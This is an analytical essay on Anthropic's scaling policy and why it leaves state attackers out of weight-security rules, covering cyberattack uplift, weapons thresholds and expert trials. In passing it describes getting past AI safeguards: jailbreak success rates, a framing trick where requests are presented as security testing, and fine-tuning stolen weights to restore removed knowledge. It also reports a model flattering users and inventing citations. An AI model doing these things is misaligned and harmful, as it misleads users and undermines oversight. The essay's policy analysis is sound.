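Hacking campaigns with government links aren't evidence of what criminals can do, because the hackers may have official training, money or protection. This applies to the Russian espionage group that used AI to keep its malware undetected and to Vapor Panda, a Chinese group. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, Vapor Panda used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days.

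One espionage operation is evidence about how many people it takes to find zero-days. Anthropic investigated a Chinese-speaking team, probably based in Changsha, whose members included two undergraduates. The team had Claude search for flaws in security products and network equipment around the clock, and a single workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The team confirmed several flaws in its own laboratory.

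Anthropic classes this as espionage because the team collected information that matched state priorities, but doesn't name an agency behind the team. The students may have had help that Anthropic couldn't see. If they didn't, a criminal group could hire people like them, and a standard that depends on zero-days being scarce would already be out of date.

### Who can use the strongest models

AISI switched off Astra's safeguards against hacking before testing it, which criminals can't do with the public version. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about one in twelve still gets through. Frequent refusals would disrupt an intrusion because it takes many steps. OpenAI also watches higher-risk accounts more closely. But someone who found a reliable jailbreak would face far fewer interruptions.

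Criminals can avoid these safeguards by choosing another model. The FBI found that attackers using ARTEX mostly chose Chinese models, particularly the cheap DeepSeek Flash family, which showed no obvious safeguards when users presented their requests as security testing. These models are much less capable than Astra, which may be why the attacks have relied on familiar weaknesses.

The difference may not last. Haigh expects that in 2027 open-weight models will match what Astra did on Zero Energy. This agrees with Epoch AI's estimate that open models trail closed ones at hacking by six to seven months, which would put the date around March or April 2027.

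Theft could give non-state attackers state-level hacking ability sooner. A gang that stole a model as good at hacking as Astra could use it against every other developer, so the whole industry's security would depend partly on its least protected developer.

AI models are getting better at hacking so quickly that any fixed count of capable groups is unreliable. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, task length would have grown about sixteenfold between May 2025, when version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect, and December 2026. Task length doesn't translate directly into a number of dangerous groups, and AISI had only six tasks that took experts eight hours or more. But Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so they were too easy to show the limit of its ability.

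### Defenders with the same tools

An AI developer is better placed than most victims because it can use its strongest model before anyone outside can. Anthropic could use Mythos to find and fix flaws in its own systems while the gangs that threaten it are still using DeepSeek, which would leave thieves fewer zero-days to exploit. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that Anthropic launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software when it announced Mythos Preview. *FBI's Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers' use of AI tools* (Otto, 2026) reports on a 90-day FBI effort to help organisations withstand fast AI-driven intrusions.

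A head start of several months helps defenders only if they use it. A model finds a flaw in a few hours, but then the software's maker has to write a fix and every customer has to install it. The NCSC now advises organisations to fix exposed systems within hours instead of days. A developer also depends on software and cloud services from many other companies, and a thief needs only one route that nobody has closed.

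Some of Anthropic's controls should work even against an intruder with zero-days. The weights are large, so a strict cap on outgoing data would still slow the theft, unless the intruder could disable the cap.

AI also gives a gang only some of a state's advantages. It can't supply legal cover, for example, or staff who recruit informants. A developer that wanted to stop gangs with strong AI would therefore need the defences against sophisticated hacking at RAND's fourth level, but could skip some of that level's measures against spies who apply for jobs. That would still be a much higher standard than one meant to stop criminals who rely on known flaws.

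## Whether state-level protection was judged unnecessary or out of reach

Anthropic has given two reasons for leaving state attackers out of its security standard. In its 2025 policy, it predicted that the model would add little to the harm states can already do. In its February 2026 risk report, it wrote that state attackers remain out of scope because defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

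A company might leave states out of its security rules both because it can't stop them and because it believes they would gain little from stealing the weights. But the two reasons would stop applying under different conditions. If Anthropic excludes states because they would gain little, it should include them once tests show they would gain a lot. If it excludes them because it can't stop them, it should include them once its security is good enough, and until then it should say that it is accepting a risk.

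The sentence in the 2026 report doesn't settle why Anthropic excluded state-level attackers. The exclusion was already in the policy by March 2025, and the later sentence may describe the company's defences rather than the reason for the rule.

### How far out of reach

When Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, it quoted RAND's 2024 report to illustrate how hard the higher security levels are to reach. The report says that SL5, the level meant to stop the strongest states' top-priority operations, is "currently not possible" and "will likely require assistance from the national security community". But Anthropic's standard also leaves out the far smaller, routine state operations that SL4 is meant to stop. The quotations don't cover SL4, so they aren't evidence that a company couldn't reach that level alone.

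Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, explained it the same day in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability that its models would cross the thresholds tied to state-level security within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed programmes by then without pausing AI development, perhaps for years, or prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be similar. For example, the company might have to offer its models only in very limited settings.

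Karnofsky seems to think that a company could achieve state-level security if it stopped serving the public, moved its weights to isolated machines and let very few people near them. He considers that out of reach within two years for a company that is still releasing leading models. This is partly a judgement about what the protection is worth, and somebody who thought the risk was higher might accept those restrictions.

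ASL-3 cost Anthropic much less. The company says it implemented the safeguards alone and at reasonable cost. When it activated them, it reported that 5.2 per cent of its staff worked on security, which was near the bottom of the range it had planned for. It could probably have afforded more security staff, but they wouldn't necessarily have enabled it to stop a state.

Other developers reveal less about their progress. Outsiders can't tell from OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's public frameworks whether either company has reached SL4.

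Anthropic is working on stronger protection. In version 3.0 of its policy, it promised to fund and complete "moonshot" research projects on security against "the world's best-resourced attackers". It also planned to keep central records of all its critical AI development work, and to have AI search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI models. By April 2026, Anthropic had launched the projects and set more detailed goals for them. But it could complete them without finding a solution, and it didn't commit in the policy to reaching SL4 or SL5 by any date.

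Part of the solution might be diplomatic. For its most demanding threshold, Anthropic recommends matching security to the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Members of the regime wouldn't have to guard against theft by each other. This could make protection much cheaper, but the Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention, so the regime would have to be able to detect violations.

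### Protection against states for AI research

Difficulty alone doesn't explain why Anthropic left state attackers out of its security rules for biological and chemical weapons risk, because it included them elsewhere in the same policy. In version 2.2, Anthropic required security against "state-level adversaries" for any model that reached AI R&D-5, the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically. It expected that such a model might need even stronger security.

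Anthropic defined the speed-up in terms of effective training compute, which is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in methods. It estimated that between 2018 and 2024 this grew each year by a factor of:

**4.2 (more computing power) × 2.8 (more efficient methods) × 3 (improvements made after training) ≈ 35**

Two years of growth at that rate would be a factor of 1,225 (35 × 35), which Anthropic rounds to about 1,000. A model would reach AI R&D-5 if Anthropic observed or projected that much growth in a single year.

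A large state would gain a great deal from stealing such a model, so Anthropic's two rules are consistent. Anthropic required protection against states except where it expected them to gain little from the theft.

But Anthropic had to meet one requirement much sooner than the other, which weakens the comparison. It activated ASL-3 eight days after version 2.2 took effect. AI R&D-5 was a long way off, and even in February 2026 Anthropic thought its best model was far from able to fully automate AI research. Anthropic also hadn't defined ASL-4 in detail. So it could promise protection against states without having to provide it yet.

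Anthropic's actions as the deadline approached are better evidence of how much difficulty mattered. In version 2.2, it described the safeguards in its table of thresholds, including the state-level requirement, as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Nine months later, Anthropic wrote that the stronger protections "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action", and it dropped the requirement.

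Anthropic also recalled that when it wrote the original policy in 2023, it thought one company would probably find it difficult or impossible to make its models robust against misuse by state-level actors. It hoped that governments would see the danger and help by the time it needed such measures. So Anthropic already doubted that it could protect against states on its own before it wrote the sentence that excludes them on grounds of risk.

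The security requirement for AI research would eventually have covered weapons risk too, because a general-purpose model has only one set of weights, and a model that can transform AI research will probably also be very good at biology. Under version 2.2, the weapons threshold would have set the level of security only until a model reached AI R&D-5. That model's weights would then have needed protection against states, however little it helped their weapons programmes.

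### Lower safeguards if a rival goes ahead

Under a footnote in version 2.2, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if another developer reached a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic argues that its own model would then add little risk, so it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the October 2024 version, lists this footnote among the additions.

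The idea goes back to METR's original proposal for such policies, which Karnofsky quotes. METR suggested that a developer might carry on if others were scaling up dangerously, but only after it had tried every other way to stop them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would also have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic's footnote is looser because it doesn't require the company to try everything else first.

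The footnote fits both explanations for leaving out states. It argues that the added risk is small, since a state that can steal an equally good model from a careless rival gains little from a second one. It also admits that Anthropic might not want to take on burdens its competitors avoid. The argument about risk would also apply to terrorists, who could steal from the same rival, so it doesn't explain why the rules leave out only states.

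The footnote is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 baseline. The baseline excludes rival models from Anthropic's measure of danger, but the footnote allows Anthropic to consider them when deciding what protection to apply.

### What changed in version 3.0

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, summarises the change. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic now argues that some of those commitments make sense only if other companies match them.

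Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that the higher requirements would be hard to meet on its own. The second was that the US government had moved away from safety and towards competitiveness and growth. The third was that its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. It couldn't make a strong case that the risk was high either, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act.

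Karnofsky puts less weight on politics. He says the lack of regulation wasn't a recent discovery and that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, mainly to correct flaws in the policy's design. That would mean he started around February 2025, before Anthropic said in version 2.2 that its safeguards were achievable. He doesn't say that doubts about stopping states prompted him, so the dates are only weak evidence that Anthropic knew its promise was unrealistic when it repeated the promise.

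The table compares the earlier requirements for weight security with what Anthropic recommended to the industry and planned for itself in the new version.

| What a model could do | Version 2.2 requirement | Version 3.0 recommendation for the industry | Anthropic's own plan in version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons | ASL-3, against non-state attackers | Precautions against opportunistic theft | At least ASL-3 |
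| Help better-resourced teams make more advanced weapons | ASL-4 expected | Roughly SL4, for novel weapons | At least ASL-3 |
| Speed up AI research dramatically | At least ASL-4, against state attackers | Roughly SL4 | Research on stronger security, with no promised level |

For novel weapons and AI research, Anthropic recommends SL4, security that would stop most state operations, but doesn't promise to provide it. It accepts that the risk calls for this level, so only cost, difficulty and competition can explain why it makes no such promise.

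A model that crossed Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons could significantly help a well-funded team of experts, such as a state programme. Anthropic could then no longer claim that a state would gain little from stealing the model. Yet the company guarantees only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which does not aim to stop states that target it. The only reason left for not covering those states would be the difficulty of stopping them.

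Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. If it is clearly ahead of its competitors, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all the competitors at its level can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Both promises cover only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic will for now identify by their effect on AI research. A model that helped a state make a novel weapon would trigger these promises only if it could also transform AI research.

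The goals in Anthropic's new roadmap are public targets, "not hard commitments", and the company will grade its own progress towards them. In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. It already had that freedom, and because the addition doesn't require a pause, outsiders can't use it to hold the company to one.

### If keeping states out were cheap

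If protection against states cost nothing, Anthropic would surely accept it, because even a small reduction in risk would be worth having. So cost must be part of the reason the rules don't require it, even if states would gain as little as Anthropic predicts.

A more useful question is whether Anthropic would still leave states out of its security rule if stopping them cost the same as stopping criminals and terrorists. In the earlier invented example, a theft by one novice group added 0.0009 catastrophes a year, and a state's own use of a stolen model added 0.001. A developer who believed those figures and paid to stop the novice group would, to be consistent, have to pay as much to stop the state.

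To exclude states on risk alone, with the cost of protection held equal, Anthropic has to believe both that they would gain very little from a stolen model and that they would almost never lose control of it. Suppose the model raised a state's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points instead of 0.1. The theft would then add 0.0001 catastrophes a year, a ninth of the novice group's figure. But a 5% chance that the state's copy reached everyone would add another 0.009.

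Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are the best evidence, though indirect, that it thinks states would gain little from a model that helps beginners. Anthropic described these recommendations as what would keep catastrophic risks reliably low if every developer followed them, and said it couldn't promise to follow them if others didn't. It therefore had less reason to limit them to what one company could manage. It recommended roughly SL4 for novel weapons and for automated research, but still didn't recommend protection against states for known weapons.

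However, Anthropic had its own interests at stake in the recommendations. In February 2026, it said its models might already have reached the threshold for known weapons, but not the one for novel weapons. Recommending SL4 for known weapons would have meant admitting that it might already be falling short, while recommending SL4 for abilities its models didn't yet have placed no immediate burden on it. But Anthropic designed its risk reports partly to publicise gaps between its practice and its recommendations, so it had an easy way to make such an admission.

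Anthropic's future decisions could provide clearer evidence. Version 3.0 commits Anthropic to a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it greatly reduces the risk and would be no greater a burden for Anthropic than for the competitor. Suppose another developer reached SL4 while still serving the public. If Anthropic followed and then claimed protection against states for its weapons-relevant models, difficulty had probably held it back. If Anthropic could easily match SL4 but still saw no reason to apply it to models relevant to known weapons, its original explanation would look much stronger.

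### The case for a standard a company can meet

Even if Anthropic left out state attackers because stopping them was too difficult, it may have been right to choose a standard it could reach. Karnofsky argues that these policies work by putting pressure on a company. Once it has publicly called a safeguard necessary, it would be embarrassed to fall short, so departments with other priorities help build it. He believes this is how Anthropic made its models so resistant to jailbreaks, an effort that involved research, production systems, customer complaints and partners' cloud platforms.

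He thinks the ASL-3 target led Anthropic to build up its security capacity faster and to put much more work into limiting outgoing data, which he considers a fairly good bet. Those limits would hinder any thief, so a target that covers only non-state attackers can still bring some protection against states.

According to Karnofsky, preparing for ASL-4 lacked the urgency that had driven the work on ASL-3. The goals were so daunting and abstract that the company could either gamble on projects that would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve its security gradually and hope the requirement didn't take effect soon.

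He also warns that people who think a rule is unreasonable tend to follow its wording but neglect its purpose. Complying with it may take employees away from more useful safety work, and the whole approach may lose support. He wants the greatest reduction in risk for a given amount of "business pain". On that view, the difficulty of stopping states is a good reason to spend the money elsewhere.

Karnofsky used to emphasise protecting model weights and still thinks it extremely important. But he now has a better sense of how hard it is to keep out the strongest attackers, and isn't sure that weight security should come before other kinds of security. He worries that Anthropic's focus on it drew effort away from many small, unglamorous improvements that would help against a wide range of threats.

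This is a good argument for aiming at something achievable first. It doesn't justify telling the public that states would gain little, unless that is also true. A company can set a realistic target and say openly that it leaves part of the risk uncovered.

### Whether Anthropic presented difficulty as low risk

Timing is part of the reason to suspect that the difficulty of stopping states influenced Anthropic's judgment that protection against them was unnecessary. Anthropic limited the standard to non-state attackers before it had tested that judgment. Its later assessment of Claude Opus 4 found what it had predicted, which gives the judgment some support, but Anthropic both made the prediction and assessed the result.

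Karnofsky gives a reason to be wary of that judgement. While Anthropic was preparing for ASL-4, he felt that its risk assessment "was subject to distortive pressure". If staff had concluded that a model was too close to CBRN-4, the company would have needed security it didn't know how to provide, and might have had to stop. They therefore had a strong incentive to conclude that the model was still far enough below that threshold. The case for excluding states from ASL-3 depends on the same conclusion, so the difficulty of providing the security could have influenced the finding about risk without anybody being dishonest.

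If he is right, the rewrite should have made Anthropic's later assessments more reliable, because crossing a threshold no longer commits the company to something it cannot do. Anthropic has become more willing to say worrying things about its models. In June 2026, it wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. But Mythos 5 was also much stronger than Opus 4, so the change in tone may be unrelated to the new policy.

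Anthropic's treatment of insiders also supports this suspicion. When it narrowed the footnote on employees in May 2025, it argued only that the risk from them was small. Karnofsky has since written that some colleagues believed ASL-3 should stop even technical staff with authorised access to the weights, which he thinks would have been unrealistic in the time available. He doesn't say this is why Anthropic changed the footnote, but the difficulty gave the company a practical reason to exclude these employees, and its public explanation didn't mention that reason.

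Most public criticism of version 3.0 has been about broken promises rather than states. One critic, in a comment on LessWrong, recalled that Anthropic employees had almost always presented the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, said the rewrite confirmed his view that the policy was empty. Karnofsky replies in his post that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise its commitments, including when competitors didn't adopt similar ones. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that the promises were binding, and that Anthropic is responsible for this.

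Anthropic's openness about the rewrite counts in its favour. It says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but chose not to because that would have undermined the spirit of the policy. A company that wanted to present every difficulty as a low risk would be unlikely to publish that explanation, or the sentence about security it hasn't achieved.

Anthropic probably expected states to gain little from an ASL-3 model, knew it couldn't stop them from stealing one anyway, and so had no pressing reason to test that expectation further. None of these documents is evidence that anyone at the company believed states would gain a lot and wrote the opposite. Anthropic's 2025 policy was incomplete because it gave only the low risk as a reason for not protecting against states, and left out the company's inability to stop them. Google DeepMind is more open about this kind of trade-off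 when it explains its security level for cyberattacks.

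## Evidence that would raise the requirement to state level

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic decided not to require protection against states, but it expected that any model reaching CBRN-4, the threshold for substantial help to state weapons programmes, would need ASL-4 security against state-level thieves. Anthropic has since replaced CBRN-4 and revised the replacement. Under the current policy, no finding about a model's biological or chemical capabilities would oblige the company to protect its weights from states.

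### The original trigger

When Anthropic introduced CBRN-4 in March 2025, its examples of dangerous help were broader than its working definition. The examples included greatly speeding up existing weapons work, while the definition required a model to raise new PhD biologists to about world-class level. A model that halved the time a government needed to make a known weapon, but left its scientists well short of world class, would fit the examples without meeting the definition.

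By November 2025, Anthropic was also describing the threshold in terms of existing programmes. *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025), a blogger's commentary on the document Anthropic published with that model, quotes part of the definition as lifting a second-tier state programme "to the sophistication and success of a first-tier one". The blogger objects that a model could help a state a great deal and still not meet this definition. Iraq's biological programme in 1985, for example, probably wasn't even second-tier. A model that made it merely competent wouldn't have qualified, though it would have changed a lot for a government that was already using chemical weapons.

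Anthropic never worked out what ASL-4 would involve for biological weapons, but it promised to describe the necessary safeguards before training or deploying any model that reached the threshold. If it had found that a model reached the threshold, it would at least have had to decide whether those safeguards needed to stop state attackers.

### Two versions of the novel-weapons threshold

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced CBRN-4 with a threshold for novel weapons, also labelled CB-2, that didn't mention state programmes. It covered significant help to "threat actors", with "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as the example, and applied only to weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

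Anthropic revised this in version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026, "to better track the threat model of concern". The revised text, which Anthropic kept in version 3.4, requires a model to "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to making novel weapons. With the model's help, a well-resourced team would have to be able to do everything from designing the weapon to deploying it without recruiting one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top universities. It compares what the team could do with the model to what the team could have done with the best AI models of 2023.

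| Policy version | Help that crosses the threshold | Weapons covered | Weight security Anthropic attaches | Weight security it recommends to the industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 and 2.2 (March 2025 to February 2026) | Substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes | All CBRN weapons | ASL-4 expected | The same |
| 3.0 to 3.2 (February to May 2026) | Significant help to, for example, expert-backed teams | Novel weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 | At least as strong as ASL-3 | Roughly SL4 |
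| 3.3 and 3.4 (from May 2026) | Replacing a world-leading specialist | Novel weapons as damaging as COVID-19, or worse | At least as strong as ASL-3 | Roughly SL4 |

The May revision made the threshold easier to cross by no longer requiring a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but harder to cross by requiring more than significant help. A model that made expert teams much faster but produced few good ideas might have crossed the February threshold, and would probably fall short of the current one. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a site that tracks companies' policies, Anthropic described the change as a clarification rather than a substantive revision.

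For a model that crosses CB-2, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to "an expanded set of potential use cases". Filters can cover more uses by blocking more topics, but this expansion doesn't make the weights harder to steal, because a thief takes the same files whatever the intended use.

In February, Anthropic said it hadn't extended its filters to novel weapons because blocking every relevant use could hold back beneficial life sciences research, and because it wasn't sure that any way of making the risk very low would benefit society on balance. This is a reasonable worry about filters, but a poor reason to accept weaker security. Keeping a foreign intelligence service away from the weights doesn't stop a vaccine researcher from asking Claude a question. The researcher would suffer only if the security were so demanding that Anthropic had to restrict its service.

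### Trials with experts

By the time Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report, it had three kinds of evidence on how much its models could help people with advanced training. All three involved human experts, and Anthropic labelled them as tests for ASL-4.

In the first, designed by Deloitte, PhD-level experts had to work out a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a challenging virus. Those using Claude Opus 4.6 produced protocols with an average of 5.6 critical failures. Anthropic had decided that an average of 1.8 or more would rule out the level of ability it was worried about, and the result was well above that.

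A simple calculation gives a sense of that margin. If critical failures occur independently and at random, then:

**share of protocols with no critical failure = e^(−average number of failures)**

If failures occurred at random, an average of 1.8 per protocol would leave about 17% of protocols with none, and an average of 5.6 would leave about 0.4%. But careful experts make fewer errors than careless ones, so the true share of sound protocols could be higher. The average also doesn't show how well the best participants did.

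The result is also less reassuring about a state than about an amateur. Staff in a weapons programme's laboratory can see that a step has failed, look for the cause and try again. Five or six serious mistakes in a written protocol might end a lone novice's project but only delay a programme by some months. The trial is good evidence that experts couldn't get a working protocol straight from Opus 4.6, but weaker evidence that the model would have been no use to them.

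The second trial asked PhD-level experts to write detailed reports on novel biological workflows. Other experts judged how worrying the results were, and some examples concerned some of them, but none concerned them all. This finding is hard to interpret without a rule for settling disagreements. If one expert recognises a dangerous idea that the others miss, the majority's lack of concern is weak evidence that the idea is safe.

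In the third exercise, specialists in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days discussing weapons ideas and designs with the model. They generally found it a useful "force multiplier" that made research faster and broader, and praised its literature summaries and quick brainstorming. But it didn't consistently offer insights beyond the published literature. It also flattered its users, invented citations, was overconfident, and was bad at telling valuable ideas from implausible ones.

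These faults might not matter much to a state programme, because its staff could check citations and discard bad ideas. The programme would gain speed from the model. But the thresholds that replaced CBRN-4 don't count faster work by experts on known weapons, so the most worrying finding matters much less under Anthropic's rewritten policy.

The automated tests were less reassuring. Opus 4.6 scored 0.60 on questions about the creative engineering of harmless biological agents, compared with 0.14 for people with PhDs, although Anthropic regards this test as a weak signal. The model passed the lower threshold on all six computational tasks involving pathogens and the upper threshold on three. It also narrowly beat the human score on a set of difficult analytical problems, 0.615 to 0.573. Anthropic's conclusion that the model couldn't provide substantial help therefore depended heavily on the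 human trials.

Anthropic said that it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of help would matter most for novel weapons, and that its tests gave only general indications of risk.

### What Anthropic found in Mythos 5

Four months later, Anthropic had a much stronger model. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, dated 9 June, the company judged that the model didn't cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

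| Date | Model | Threshold | Anthropic's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | CBRN-4 | ASL-4 not needed |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | CBRN-4 | Not crossed |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Novel weapons, first version | Not crossed |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Novel weapons, revised version | Not crossed, but much less clear |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Novel weapons, revised version | Not crossed |
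| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Novel weapons, revised version | Not crossed |

Anthropic originally excluded states because, in 2025, it expected testing to confirm that its models wouldn't meaningfully increase the harm state attackers could do. The finding that Mythos 5 significantly helps well-resourced attackers seems to contradict that expectation.

By Anthropic's own description, a well-resourced team has millions of dollars and some recent PhD graduates. Almost any state programme has at least that, so the description fits governments even if Anthropic meant only wealthy private groups. A first-rate programme, such as the one the US government believes Russia has, would plausibly gain much less than a team of recent graduates. But Anthropic's exclusion covers every state that targets the company, including any with good hackers and mediocre biologists, as North Korea may have.

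A better defence is that the help might not lead to a catastrophe, because states fear retaliation or because gains on paper don't carry over to the laboratory. Either could be true, but Anthropic gave a different reason in 2025. It predicted the results of its own tests, and that prediction appears to have been wrong for its strongest models.

Anthropic can say that Mythos 5 significantly helps such attackers but hasn't crossed CB-2, because the revised threshold requires more than significant help. The first version required that a model "significantly help threat actors", which is very close to what Anthropic wrote about Mythos 5, but that version applied only to weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the first threshold depends on what kind of weapon it could help with, which Anthropic's finding doesn't specify.

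Anthropic revised the threshold 14 days before it published that finding, much as it had narrowed the insider rule eight days before activating ASL-3. This timing is less suspicious, because the company had less to gain from the change. Crossing CB-2 would have required it to extend its filters, identify the most worrying routes to a novel weapon and advise policymakers about them, but not to improve its weight security. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published two days after the revision, covered a model that was no more capable than the company's best, so Anthropic had no obvious need for an easier test for that release.

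In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that the biology and hacking skills of Mythos-class models posed "a substantial risk of uplift to malicious actors". It therefore added biology and chemistry filters to the public version, Fable 5, alongside its existing weapons filters. The company admitted that the filters sometimes block harmless requests and are stricter than it would like.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so a thief would face none of these filters. An unfiltered copy becomes more valuable to somebody with the means to steal it as Anthropic relies more on filters to make a model safe for the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, describes the same arrangement.

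jc-aiwiki's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, an outside summary, reports that teams of general biologists using Mythos 5 outperformed teams of specialists in a tabletop study, an exercise on paper. The result is consistent with Anthropic's verdict, because outperforming specialists on paper isn't the same as replacing one of the few hundred best in the world. If the summary is accurate, the result would still count against the assumption that a weak programme can't make up for its lack of specialists.

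### An outside review

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines the public evidence for the September finding. The reviewers agree that the model probably doesn't cross CB-2 but think the evidence is thin.

Anthropic relied mainly on experts who found that the model lacked strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. Experts had found largely the same weaknesses in Opus 4.6. The reviewers think fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and count only three who gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few people, replacing one sceptic with one alarmed expert could change the overall impression.

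The reviewers also question an automated test in which the model had to analyse and design RNA sequences. Anthropic allowed it two hours of tool use and one million tokens (word fragments), which cost about $50 at Anthropic's prices. The human participants had two to three hours each, and the reviewers estimate that their time was worth two to ten times as much as the model's allowance. Models often do better on difficult problems when they can work for longer, so the score may understate what Mythos 5.1 can do.

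This matters particularly for states. A programme that spent $1 million on computing at the same price could give the model 20,000 times the allowance in the test. Most of that would probably be wasted, because reasoning can't replace every experiment. But an attacker with a stolen copy would have no reason to stop at one million tokens, so a test meant to rule out help to such an attacker should allow more.

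The reviewers' most serious complaint is that Anthropic has disclosed no independent check of the biological and chemical findings, although it let outsiders test a near-final version of the model for other risks. They cite SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic risk report as an example of what such a check could involve. An outside assessor would see the unpublished data, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion.

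### Findings that would settle what states gain

Three kinds of result would bear directly on whether states gain too much from stolen models for Anthropic to leave state attackers out of its security requirement. Evidence that states lose control of stolen models, or that criminals can now hack as well as states, would also support stronger security, but for reasons unrelated to what a state's own scientists gain.

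| Finding | How to observe it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Expert teams achieve much more with the model | Assign PhD-level teams at random to work with or without it on a harmless project | Written trials and small panels of experts |
| Weak state programmes gain a lot | Test isolated teams that lack specialists; have governments compare the model with problems that held up past programmes | A reported tabletop study, and no direct evidence |
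| Further training restores knowledge the developer removed | Retrain a copy inside the company and repeat the expert tests | Anthropic considers it plausible |

A proper trial with experts would need far more people than Anthropic's panels. Suppose 30% of teams could complete a harmless laboratory project without the model and 60% could with it. Researchers would need about 42 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With three biologists to a team, that is about 250 people.

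This trial would be expensive, but not unreasonably so. The reviewers estimate that a suitable scientist would be paid roughly $150 to $250 an hour. If each worked the 156 hours that novices had in the large laboratory trial, wages would total about $6 million to $10 million, far less than the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4. Grading each team's progress instead of recording success or failure would make the trial cheaper because it would need fewer teams. If the model raised the average grade by one standard deviation, a measure of how much teams normally differ, about 17 teams in each group would be enough.

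The researchers would need to decide in advance what would count as a large gain, as Anthropic did with its limit of 1.8 critical failures. They should also measure how long each team takes, because a strong team might finish with or without the model, and the success rates would then be equal even if the model had halved the work.

Speeding up a state's weapons programme adds risk because the state then has the weapon for longer. In the earlier invented example, a state's finished weapon had a 1% chance of being released each year. Suppose a programme would certainly succeed after ten years, but a stolen model cuts that to five. The state then has the weapon for five extra years, each adding 0.01 expected catastrophes, about 11 times what theft by one novice group added in the same example. A model that is only a "force multiplier", with no original ideas, could therefore matter a good deal.

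Researchers can't experiment on a real weapons programme, so evidence about weak programmes has to be indirect. They could recruit capable biologists who aren't specialists, cut them off from outside advice as a secret programme would, and test whether the model makes up for the missing expertise and advice. Ordinary expert trials don't test this, because participants who can ask a colleague or search freely have less need of a model.

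Some governments keep records of why their own former weapons programmes, or those they inspected, stalled. Officials could secretly test whether a current model can solve the problems that stalled them, and tell the developer only whether it helped a lot or a little. Intelligence agencies might also learn that a government is trying to obtain a model for its weapons scientists, which would suggest that the scientists expect it to help them. A developer could act on either kind of evidence, even though the public couldn't verify it.

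The last finding would be the easiest to obtain. Anthropic removed some training data to make its models less dangerous, and said in February that this had somewhat reduced their scores on the biological tests. It added that a sophisticated attacker with the weights could plausibly reverse the effect by fine-tuning.

An ordinary customer or jailbreaker can't do this to Claude, and most criminals would struggle to find the right data. A state with both AI engineers and biologists would be much better placed. The removal therefore works best against the attackers Anthropic already tries to stop and least against states, which its security rules aren't built to stop. If Anthropic ran its expert tests only on the model as trained, it assessed the risk from states using a weaker model than the one they could end up with.

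Anthropic could find out how much this matters by restoring the missing knowledge to a copy of its model, on isolated machines, and giving the copy to the same experts. OpenAI did something similar when it fine-tuned gpt-oss for biology before releasing it. If the retrained copy were hardly better, Anthropic's findings would also apply to a thief who retrained the model. If it enabled teams of recent graduates to do what otherwise takes a world-leading specialist, the model would have crossed CB-2 for anyone able to steal and retrain it, even if the version on sale had not.
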